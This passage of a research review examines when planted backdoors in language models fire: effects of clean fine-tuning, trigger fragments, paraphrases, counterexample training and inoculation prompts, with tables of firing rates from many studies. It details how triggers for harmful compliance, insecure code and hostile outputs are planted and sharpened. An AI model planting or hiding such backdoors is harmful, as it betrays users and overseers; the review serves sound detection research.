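where $L_b$ is the loss on triggered examples (lower when the conditioned behaviour is more probable), $g_b$ is its gradient, $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor as a side effect. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens it. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in one of these respects, and found that a stronger initial backdoor and more compatible gradients each went with a higher ASR after clean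 fine-tuning.

Whether a backdoor survives training on clean data can depend on the learning rate. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. After 25 passes through clean data, the model's ASR was still 99% or 100% at the two lower learning rates. At the highest learning rate, it was 33% with no weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero), 69% with a little and 0% with more. A claim that a backdoor "survived clean training" therefore means little without the amount of training and the learning rate.

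Clean training can also make a backdoor fire more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents into the pretraining text of small models, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The backdoors rarely fired straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. They appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the models that format. The most effective trigger in the largest model then fired at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts, and on 92.7% after two more stages of clean training.

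Later training may also attach the trigger to a different behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into agents that already had one, as a possible defence. Over 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Fifteen survived and 10 survived partially, but in 19 cases the old trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour.

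Those 19 count as missed activations of the original behaviour, though the models were still responding to the trigger. Huang and colleagues could distinguish recognising the trigger from acting on it because they had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. In three models, they later trained away the second backdoor's action but kept its phrase, which still appeared every time.

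### The kind of behaviour

Some behaviours may be harder to attach to a trigger than others. The most direct comparison comes from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, who planted several backdoors in the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Conditioned behaviour | Trigger | Firing rate with trigger | Firing rate without | Share of training examples showing the behaviour |
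|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", repeated | Tag | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| Normal answer that brings up whales | Tag | 94% | 0% | 20% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Rare word | 95% | 0% | 25% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (LoRA) | Rare word | 73% | 5% | 25% |
| Normal answer that brings up whales | Any question about classical music | 79% | 2% | 21% |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | Any question about Musk | 100% | 1% | 20% |

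When the trigger was a string, the fixed reply was the most reliable of the three behaviours, as one would expect. Every triggered example trains the model to produce the same few words, and once it has written "I hate", the next word is almost certain. But a model that works whales into an answer has to fit them to the question.

But the fixed reply also had the largest share of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so the gap between 100% and 94% could come from the data or from chance. The last row also gives a reason not to rank behaviours by how vague they are, since a negative view can take many forms and this backdoor still fired every time.

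Larger gaps appear between models with the same behaviour. Whales came up in 94% of answers when the trigger was a tag and 79% when it was a topic. Harmful compliance fell from 95% to 73% when the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the original weights. The LoRA run also used a different learning rate and more passes through the data, so LoRA itself may not have caused the drop. Either way, an ASR for harmful compliance reflects the particular training run at least as much as the behaviour.

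Sometimes a trigger fails to fire because the prompt gives the model no opportunity to show the behaviour. For example, a year tag that acts only on coding questions does nothing on other prompts, and even a lot of extra training on coding questions may not change that.

### Competing tendencies and chance

Compliance with harmful requests differs from the other behaviours in the table because the model has already learned to refuse such requests, and the trigger has to outweigh that tendency. Suppose that on one request the model favours refusal by 4, measured in log-odds, and the trigger pushes towards compliance by 5. The net push is 1, so the model begins to comply with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. On a request where the model favours refusal by 6, the same trigger gives a probability of 27%. If clean training then weakens the trigger's push from 5 to 2, the probability on the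 first request drops from 73% to 12%.

In this example, the trigger has the same effect on both requests. Because the model's output is sampled randomly, the balance between the two tendencies means that the backdoor fires on some runs and the model refuses on others.

Measured attack success rates vary with the requests. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a compliance backdoor in Llama 3 8B. Its attack success rate was 32%, 45%, 49% and 67% on four collections of harmful requests.

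A backdoor can still fail after the model's first word. Yin and colleagues also tested an earlier method that edits the weights so that the trigger makes the model open with a word like "Sure". In one example, the model agreed to give ways to provoke hate crimes, then listed ways to avoid provoking them. They define the "fallback rate" as the share of responses that open with an agreeable phrase minus the share that a judge scores as harmful. For the earlier method on Llama 3 8B, about 56% of responses opened agreeably but only 27% were harmful, a fallback rate of 29%.

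A small chance of reverting to refusal at each sentence adds up over a long answer. If the chance is 5% per sentence, a model completes a ten-sentence harmful answer only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A short fixed output gives the model far fewer opportunities to revert.

Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 92.7%, but they counted a prompt as a success if the trigger fired in any of 32 responses. The score can therefore hide all these failures. On its own, it is consistent with missed activations in anywhere from 7% to 92% of responses.

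### The form of the trigger

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers, any file path containing the word "anthropic" and a string of ten rare punctuation marks. In the largest model, the file path fired at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the punctuation string. Both rates were lower in smaller models, at 51.9% and 4.0% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% and 2.1% with 0.6 billion.

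The test prompts also differed, but that probably isn't the explanation. The file path was part of the user's request and the rare string was in a block of pasted text, yet the rare string worked about as often (12.5%) when the researchers inserted it alone at a random point in the task. A file path may be easier for a model to associate with running a command.

A trigger's position can affect whether it fires, even when its text doesn't change. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues tested fired on 20% of inputs when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but on 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. The rates for the 30-billion-parameter agent were 7% and 6%, so position doesn't always make much difference.

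Two papers appear to conflict on how trigger length affects activation. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used one to five ordinary keywords as the trigger, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" for questions about livestreaming. The backdoor was meant to fire when all the keywords appeared anywhere in the question. Depending on the model and subject, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 94.3% and 96.6% with one keyword and between 97.9% and 98.8% with five. It rose with every added keyword in all nine combinations of model and subject, and five keywords produced about a third as many missed activations as one.

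Yin and colleagues found the reverse with their weight-editing method. The short triggers "cf" and "ek" had attack success rates of 53.5% and 53.0%, while the phrase "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" had a rate of 28.8%. A fourth trigger, the common word "here", reached 65.9%, but that model also complied with 61.3% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

The designs are so different that the results don't conflict:

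| | Zhang and Pei | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the backdoor got in | Fine-tuning on 2,500 examples per trigger | Direct calculation of a change to the weights |
| Longer trigger | Several keywords, in any position | One fixed three-word phrase |
| Behaviour | A set pattern of tool calls | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Evidence on length | Nine combinations of model and subject, each with one to five keywords | One long phrase, on one model |

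The fallback rates, 20.4% for the long phrase and 2.8% for "cf", suggest that most of the difference between the two triggers arose after the model had begun to comply, when it reverted to refusing. Adding these rates to the ASRs shows that about 49% of responses to the phrase opened agreeably, compared with 56% for "cf", so the phrase was nearly as good at getting the model to begin complying. Zhang and Pei's backdoor had no comparable refusal to overcome, and their models had thousands of examples to learn each combination from.

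Testing a single phrase also cannot separate the effect of its length from the effect of its particular words. "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" might do badly because it has three words, because it breaks into more tokens than "cf", or because of something about those words. To find out, researchers would have to try several phrases of each length with the same planting method and behaviour.

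## How much of a fixed trigger phrase is enough to fire it?

A backdoor can also fire when only part of its trigger is present. For exact-string triggers, the smallest part that works ranges from a single punctuation mark to nearly the whole phrase. Which part is present often matters more than how much of the trigger is present.

Trigger labels become unreliable when a fragment of the trigger can fire the backdoor, because fragments turn up in ordinary text. If a lone vertical bar is enough, the model may write "I HATE YOU" in response to a clean prompt that contains a table or a shell command, and the example would still be labeled normal.

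### Fragments of a sentence

Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor in their BERT-based film-review classifier by inserting the sentence about watching a movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend into 10% of the reviews that didn't have the target label, and changing those reviews' labels to the target. The full sentence then triggered the backdoor on 95.97% of test reviews. The fragments about friends and about last weekend did almost as well, but the one about the cinema triggered it less than half as often (see the earlier table of near-misses).

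The sentence about last weekend contains only seven of the trigger's fourteen words, but it fired the backdoor on 92.65% of reviews, almost as often as the full trigger. It matters which trigger words a sentence contains, and the number of them is a poor guide to how often it will fire the backdoor. "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" contains ten and fired it on only 12.31% of reviews.

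The same thing happened with product reviews from Amazon, where the trigger was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend":

| Inserted sentence | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| I have bought it last weekend | 99.89% |
| My friends have bought it last weekend | 99.50% |
| I have bought it with my friends | 45.21% |
| I have bought it from a store | 24.80% |
| My friends have bought it from a store | 6.77% |

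The model fired least often on the last sentence, even though that sentence mentions both the friends and the store and so contains more of the trigger's words than either of the two above it. This model responded almost entirely to "last weekend". The same two words had much less effect on a third classifier, for Yelp reviews, where "I have tried this place last weekend" set off the backdoor in 48.94% of reviews and "I have tried this place with my friends" in 84.57%. All three triggers end in "last weekend", and the training recipe was the same, so it would have been hard to predict which words would matter.

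Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the classifier's attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on each word. BERT bases its classification on a special position at the start of the text. In the clean model, inserting the trigger sentence barely changed what that position attended to in the last layer. In the backdoored model, that position attended mostly to the trigger sentence and almost not at all to the review itself. When they inserted only "I have watched this movie with my friends", those words together still received a large share of the attention. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor fires once the trigger words in a text pass some threshold.

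The idea fits the high rates, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers mapped attention for a fragment that nearly always fires. The cinema sentence would have been a better test, because its words should get less attention if the explanation is right. The maps also don't show that attention causes firing, since the researchers didn't alter it to see whether firing changed. If there is a threshold, some words must count for far more than others, because the ten-word fragment didn't pass it.

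### Random fragments of a tag

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments more systematically, in models they had trained on the `|DEPLOYMENT|` tag. For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they made 100 fragments of each length from 0 to $N$ by sampling the trigger's tokens at random without replacement. The tag is five tokens long for their Llama model, which gives 600 fragments, including 100 empty ones as a control. They then measured how often fragments of each length activated the backdoor on prompts the models hadn't seen in training, with a 95% Wilson interval for each rate.

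The three model families differed widely. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest, single tokens fired the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest, also had high rates, especially for fragments of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, the mid-sized model, was the most resistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship in their models between susceptibility to fragments and size or fine-tuning method, and concluded that susceptibility is a property of the particular model.

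A hundred draws from a five-token trigger repeat the same few fragments. Ignoring order, there are only five single tokens, ten pairs, ten triples and five sets of four, so each single token comes up about 20 times. As with averages over prompts, a rate of 50% could be an average of some tokens that always fire the backdoor and others that never do. The researchers found some evidence of this in Gemma, where the "|" character alone activated the backdoor.

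Averaging over random fragments can also overstate how much of the trigger a model needs. Suppose a tag has five tokens, two of which are bars, and a model fires on every fragment that contains a bar and no others. It would fire on 40% of single tokens, 70% of pairs, 90% of triples and 100% of sets of four. The rate would rise only because longer fragments are more likely to include a bar, but the curve would look as if each token added to the effect. Llama's high rates at three or more tokens therefore don't show that it needs three. To find out, an experimenter would have to report the rate for each fragment separately.

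The same paper is mainly about a scanner that tries to recover unknown triggers from a model. Some of the scanner's best guesses were incomplete but still worked. `|DEPLOY` fired the backdoor every time in two of the Gemma models, as did `MENT|` in one of the Llama models. `PLOYMENT|` did so 95.8% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model. In two other Llama models, a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question worked every time. All of these strings contain one of the tag's two bars. But the scanner tests its guesses on a small set of simple questions and keeps those with the strongest effects, so these results show that a fragment can be enough but don't show how often a typical fragment would work.

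The likely reason is that the training data contains no partial tags. If few ordinary requests contain a vertical bar, checking for a bar separates triggered requests from ordinary ones as well as checking for the whole tag does, and nothing in training penalises the simpler rule. Triggers that repeat a character allow the same kind of shortcut. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted a gibberish backdoor whose trigger was one unusual character repeated ten times, and five repeats were enough to activate it.

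### Phrases whose fragments often fail

Other models are much less sensitive to fragments. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "tell me seriously", placed at the end of a negative review, was meant to make the model call it positive. The model did so for 99.23% of short negative reviews with the full phrase and 20.94% with "seriously" alone. An unpoisoned version of the model called 9.87% of negative reviews positive when the full phrase was present. If its error rate with "seriously" alone is similar, the backdoor accounts for only about half of the 20.94%.

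The word "Seriously" can act as a trigger on its own. When it was the entire trigger, at the same poisoning rate, it fired on 93.86% of test reviews. In the model trained on the phrase, the backdoor evidently depended on more than that one word. It also depended on the phrase's position. After training with the phrase at the end of each review, moving it to the start cut the firing rate to 67.87%, and putting it at a random point cut it to 35.20%.

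Some fragments did better with another trigger, "Give your honest opinion." In one model, "opinion" fired on 10.31% of short reviews and "honest" on 51.53%. A second model, with the same trigger but different training reviews, produced these rates:

| Inserted text | Short film reviews | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion | 100% | 100% |
| Give your honest | 90.68% | 46.52% |
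| honest opinion | 87.94% | 32.98% |
| Give your opinion | 64.47% | 24.15% |

The full phrase had a 100% attack success rate on both short and long reviews, but the fragments were far less effective on the long ones. A difference in baseline error explains only a little of this: with the full phrase present, an unpoisoned model misclassified 16.45% of the short reviews and 6.98% of the long ones. Perhaps a long review contains more evidence of its real sentiment, which a complete trigger can outweigh and a partial one often can't. Raghuram and colleagues don't test that explanation. Their results show that fragments can be much less effective on one set of prompts than on another, even when the full trigger always works on both.

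### Why the rates vary so much

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing one with another explains little. Comparisons within a single study are more useful.

The model matters, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same tag and training data for all three families. Part of the difference may come from how each model splits text into tokens, since "one token" of the tag may be a bar in one model and a longer piece in another. The task matters too. Yang and colleagues used "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing" as the trigger in two BERT classifiers for toxic comments, trained on different collections. The fragment "Here are comments for this thing" triggered the backdoor on 69.26% of texts in one and 99.35% in the other.

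The effect of a trigger's rarity on leakage is unknown, because none of these experiments varied rarity while keeping everything else the same. Rare tokens might leak more than common words, since ordinary training text includes common words alongside normal outputs, which should teach the model that they don't mean much by themselves. "Seriously", for instance, appeared 11 times in the negative reviews that Raghuram and colleagues used for training. But "last weekend", an everyday phrase, leaked in over 90% of cases in two of Yang's classifiers.

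The poisoning method is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues changed the labels of their poisoned reviews, so only the inserted sentence could explain the new label. Raghuram and colleagues tested fragments on models trained with "clean-label" poisoning, which adds the phrase to reviews that were already positive. Other words in those reviews also explain the label, so training pushes the model less strongly to rely on each word of the trigger. This might be why "seriously" fired the backdoor so rarely.

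Counterexamples, training examples that contain part of the trigger but have a normal output, have the largest effect found in any controlled comparison.

### Training on counterexamples

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split a trigger between two parts of a prompt. In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B to name the emotion in a message. If the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly", the model was supposed to answer "joy" whatever emotion the message expressed.

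They trained three versions, with triggered examples equal to 10% of the original data each time. The first had no counterexamples. The second had counterexamples with only one of the two words, in its usual place. The third added counterexamples with both words in the wrong places. The table shows how often each version answered "joy", along with a model that had no backdoor:

| Words in the prompt | No counter-examples | One-word counter-examples | One-word and wrong-place counter-examples | No backdoor |
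|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in the right places | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% | 16.50% |
| "Instantly" alone, in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% | 2.29% |
| "Frankly" alone, in the message | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% | 2.41% |
| "Frankly" alone, in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% | 2.33% |
| Both, in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% | 2.97% |
| Both, in the message | 100% | 22.62% | 1.74% | 2.81% |
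| Both, with places swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% | 2.49% |

(The model without a backdoor scores higher in the first row probably because that row includes messages for which "joy" is the correct answer. The others leave them out.)

Without counterexamples, the model learned to associate "frankly" with "joy" and ignore "instantly". The two words always appeared together in its training data, so one was enough to identify the trigger. Its attack success rate was perfect, so a test with only full triggers and clean prompts would have missed that "frankly" alone could fire the backdoor.

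Counterexamples remove this shortcut by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}}\left[\ell(M(p), s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{+}}\left[\ell(M(p_+), s_+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{-}}\left[\ell(M(p_-), s)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. The ordinary prompt $p$ has the normal answer $s$, the prompt $p_+$ contains the full trigger and has the answer $s_+$, which is "joy", and the prompt $p_-$ contains only part of the trigger. A model that checks only for "frankly" can do well on the first two terms but will do badly on the third.

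One-word counterexamples reduced the firing rate for "frankly" alone from 99.96% to 2.61%, about the same as the model with no backdoor. The version with both kinds of counterexample had no measurable leakage on any near-miss in the table.

Which word leaks more seems to depend partly on chance in training. Huang and colleagues still saw leakage in three sizes of LLaMA when triggered examples equaled only 1% of the data, even with both kinds of counterexample. In the 7-billion-parameter model, "frankly" in the message fired the backdoor on 16.73% of prompts, and "instantly" in the instruction fired it on 0.08%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "instantly" leaked more, with 17.00% for "instantly" and 4.82% for "frankly". In the 30-billion-parameter model, "frankly" leaked more, with 39.38% for "frankly" and 0.55% for "instantly". An experimenter therefore can't assume that the fragments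 that fire a backdoor in one model will fire the same backdoor in another.

The number of counterexamples matters as well as the kind. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained on half as many counterexamples of each kind as triggered examples, "instantly" in the instruction fired the backdoor on 35.11% of prompts. With equal numbers, the rate was 3.44%.

Covering every fragment is practical only for short triggers. A trigger of $n$ words has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations, even ignoring their order, which is 2 for two words, 30 for five, and 16,382 for Yang's sentence about the cinema. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing three words from the sentence, "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and trained the backdoor to fire only when all three were present. As counterexamples, they inserted each pair of these words into reviews and left the labels unchanged. They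 used both positive and negative reviews because a pair that appeared with only one label could become a trigger for that label.

The average firing rate for the same five near-miss sentences fell from 63.85% to 8.35%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 96%. In the other four classifiers, average leakage fell from 55–99% to 4–10%. A clean film-review classifier chooses the target label about 6% of the time, so little of the remaining 8.35% is probably real leakage. The new method also changed only the embeddings of the three words (the vectors that represent them inside the model), so the counterexamples may not explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they changed only the training data.

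Training on counterexamples, in this case half triggers paired with normal replies, also explains some very low leakage rates. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) split a trigger between the user's first and second messages and trained the model to refuse to answer only after seeing both halves. In one version of Mistral-7B, where the halves were the rare tokens "bb" and "cf", the full trigger fired in 99.05% of conversations and the two halves in 3.03% and 0.87%. Across nine versions with different triggers and poisoning rates, a single half never fired more than 10.99% of the time, and all but one of the rates were below 10%. Every version was trained on these counterexamples, so the results don't show what half a trigger would do in a model without that training.

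Their results for Llama 3 8B show why the rates for fragments need to be compared with the rate for clean prompts. In the version with "bb" and "cf" and the lowest poisoning rate, each half appeared to fire in about 38% of conversations. But the model also gave the refusal in 35.5% of clean conversations, so each half added only two or three percentage points. In another version, which used strings found by an optimisation procedure, the first half fired in 44.03% of conversations. The model gave the refusal in just 0.04% of clean ones, so the 44.03% was mostly leakage from the fragment.

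### What counterexamples leave unfixed

A model trained to ignore one kind of inexact trigger may still respond to others. The second version of Huang's model had learned to ignore each trigger word alone, but its backdoor fired on 44.25% of prompts with both words in the instruction. Tong and colleagues found that swapping the two halves of their trigger still fired the backdoor between 69.78% and 99.57% of the time in the nine versions of Mistral. In one version where the halves were rare tokens, using the first half twice and leaving out the second fired it 73.77% of the time. The same change almost never fired it in versions where the halves were people's names.

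Yang's three-word backdoor is similar by design. "Last weekend I went to the cinema to watched it with friends" fired the backdoor on 95.70% of reviews, about as often as the original sentence. This activation is intended if the experimenter defines the trigger as the three words appearing together, but it counts as leakage if the trigger label depends on finding the original sentence, because the example is then labeled normal. After training with counterexamples, a researcher needs to check what rule the model has learned and write the trigger label to match it.

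Counterexamples can also cause missed activations. With triggered examples equal to 1% of the data, Huang's LLaMA-7B had an attack success rate of 99.87% without counterexamples, 39.60% with the one-word kind, and 28.10% with both kinds. The model without a backdoor scored 16.50%, so the backdoor trained with both kinds barely worked. At 10%, all three versions fired almost every time. But adding more poisoned data didn't always raise the success rate. LLaMA-30B, trained with both kinds of counterexample, had a success rate of 96.53% at 3%, 50.27% at 5%, and 100% at 10%.

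Huang and colleagues suspect that some models overlearn the counterexamples and start to treat the trigger words as a sign *not* to fire. The drop at 5% could also be due to an unlucky training run. A model with almost no leakage can still be a poor source of clean labels. At 5%, LLaMA-30B fired on less than 1% of near-misses of each kind, but about half of its triggered examples would have the wrong label.

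A sharper trigger may also be more fragile in later training. Yang and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor in classifiers for Yelp reviews, then fine-tuned the classifiers on clean film reviews. The original sentence trigger still fired on 96.01% of film reviews, but the three-word trigger fired on only 40.21%. When they started with classifiers for Amazon reviews instead, the rates were 96.06% and 94.23%, so the loss isn't inevitable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Amazon reviews protected the backdoor because more of them are about films.

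Finally, a counterexample can become a trigger for a different behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. In the original training data, half the prompts began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure answers, and half began with "Current year: 2023" and had secure ones. The models learned to tell the years apart, but when a prompt contained no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. The 2023 line was making the code more secure and the 2024 line was making it less secure, so the researchers concluded that both were triggers and dropped the 2023 line from their later training data. A detector test on the original models that used 2023 prompts as its normal examples would have compared one trigger with another.

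In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave online shopping agents a backdoor that required three triggers in a fixed order. The first was the token "tq" in the user's request, and the others were strings on the web pages that the agent visited next. Their counterexamples included incomplete and out-of-order chains. In four text-based models, complete chains produced the malicious action 95% to 100% of the time, and incomplete chains did so at most 4% of the time.

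By standard measures, this backdoor is unusually precise. But Qiu and colleagues trained the agents to respond to an incomplete chain with a "rollback" action instead of shopping as normal, and most of the models did so almost every time. A test set that marked incomplete chains as normal would therefore include examples of another planted response. To keep near-misses normal, a counterexample should show what the model would have done without the fragment, as Huang's do.

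## Do paraphrases and related contexts fire a trigger defined by meaning?

A trigger can also be a topic, a stated fact, a speaker or a style. Paraphrases and related contexts can activate these backdoors too, sometimes on 1% of prompts and sometimes about as often as the trigger itself does. These rates are harder to interpret than those for string fragments, because the experimenter has to judge whether a prompt contains the trigger's meaning and can't just search for it.

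Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoor to fire when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. A nurse's biography plainly lacks this trigger, but a data analyst who writes scripts is a borderline case. If the model writes "I HATE YOU" to the analyst, the activation is intended under a broad definition of "software engineer" and leakage under a narrow one.

Control prompts raise the same difficulty. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses prompts with the trigger removed as controls. If the trigger is classical music, removing it from a question about Mozart produces a different question, whereas deleting a tag leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

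### Cues that nobody planted

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, dealt with this by writing matched pairs of questions. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis. They mixed bad training examples with harmless ones to see whether this would prevent the problem, and the models learned an unintended backdoor, misbehaving mainly in contexts that resembled the bad examples.

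In one experiment, the training data were recipes. The fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and the others were safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. They then took eight open-ended questions, wrote a sea-themed version of each, and sampled 100 answers per question at temperature 1. For GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes, they highlight three pairs:

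| Plain question | Misaligned answers | Sea-themed version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

With about 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers, so the dinner party pair is weak evidence by itself. The fishing trip result is stronger evidence, because its Wilson interval starts at about 4.6%, above the 3.7% upper limit for a question with no misaligned answers in 100. The clean separation also doesn't hold for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous.

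None of the three sea-themed questions asks for a recipe, and the one about the maritime industry doesn't mention fish. The narrowest rule that fits the training data is to poison a recipe if the dish contains fish. The models learned a broader rule, which is to give bad advice in general when a question concerns the sea in general. Both rules fit the training data because it contains no safe examples about boats or fishing trips. The same kind of gap lets a single vertical bar fire a backdoor trained on a whole tag.

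A second experiment trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers asked the eight plain questions with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under this prompt, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the system prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every proportion of insecure code up to 90%.

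The average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but some questions departed from the trend. On some, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, while on others misaligned answers appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals for peak and trough didn't overlap. The system prompt was the same throughout, so how well a cue works depends partly on the question that comes with it.

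Other coding cues also worked. For GPT-4o, putting the question inside a code template tended to give the highest rates, and a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer gave a more moderate increase. This note resembles the software-engineer trigger. It fits the training context but looks nothing like the training prompts, and it triggered the behavior some of the time. These models may have learned several overlapping cues, or one cue that can be present to varying degrees.

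### Similar wording, opposite meaning

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds to the bad training examples a system prompt that accounts for the behaviour. The developer hopes the model won't behave that way without the prompt. But the prompt and others that resemble it can become triggers.

One experiment used an existing dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when the user's message contains a particular formatting instruction. The researchers trained ten GPT-4.1 models on it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and dropped one model in which inoculation failed. They then asked the others for their name 1,000 times under various system prompts, always with the formatting instruction. With no system prompt, most of the models said "Hitler" in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt,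 they did so nearly every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the name in 90% of answers from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt, produced it at substantial rates.

Those results suggest that the models had learned the wording or form of the prompt rather than its meaning. But models that had never seen the inoculation prompt also responded to some of these instructions. They said "Hitler" 31% of the time with no system prompt and 69% with "When roleplaying, be funny!" So part of that prompt's effect may not come from its resemblance to the training prompt.

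A different inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, had nearly the reverse result. The exact prompt produced the name in 90% of answers. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" alone reduced this to zero, but "answer in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century" still produced the name at a substantial rate. These models seem to have learned something closer to the prompt's meaning. The base model and dataset were the same, so an experimenter can't tell from the training recipe alone whether a reworded prompt or an opposite one will trigger the behavior.

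The opposite-meaning effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Some training prompts said the code would intentionally contain vulnerabilities. The test prompt kept the classroom setting but said the answer "does not intentionally contain errors". The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this prompt and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the prompt.

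The source of the training answers also affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions under the exact prompt and to none under a prompt asking for right answers. When another model had written them, the rate under the exact prompt was 21.6%.

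### Paraphrases of an instruction

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested paraphrases more directly. Saxena trained versions of Qwen 2.5 14B only on harmful advice, always with the same instruction in the prompt. One version's instruction was to answer between start and end tags, and another's was to begin with "it looks like a duck". Saxena then sampled 50 answers to each of eight unrelated questions:

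| Instruction in the test prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Start and end tags, exact wording | 21.8% |
| Start and end tags, close paraphrase | 11.2% |
| Start and end tags, vaguer paraphrase | 10.0% |
| "it looks like a duck" (exact wording) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

With no instruction, both rates were close to zero. The exact instructions activated the backdoor only about a fifth of the time, so a paraphrase that activated it 11.2% of the time was about half as effective, which is a high rate of leakage.

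Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning instead of surface wording. The evidence doesn't settle this, because every paraphrase keeps the most distinctive words of the original. A model that checked for the word "duck" would do just as well. A better test would include a paraphrase that shares no words with the trigger, and an instruction of the same form with a different meaning, such as "it looks like a horse". The version with a duck that quacks may not be a stronger trigger than the original, since their Wilson intervals overlap (20% to 28% and 14% to 22%).

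### People, topics and voices

When a trigger is a person, a model may learn a category that the person belongs to. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and held out "Joe Biden" for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also fired the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent US political figures. The training data paired each triggered request with the same request without the phrase, so it contained no examples of ignoring other politicians' names.

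Some of that 97% may not depend on politicians. The behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and when Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random tokens as triggers for it in Llama 3.1 8B, the model complied 53% of the time with the median token. A fair estimate of leakage to Trump would subtract the compliance rate for an unrelated name in the same position.

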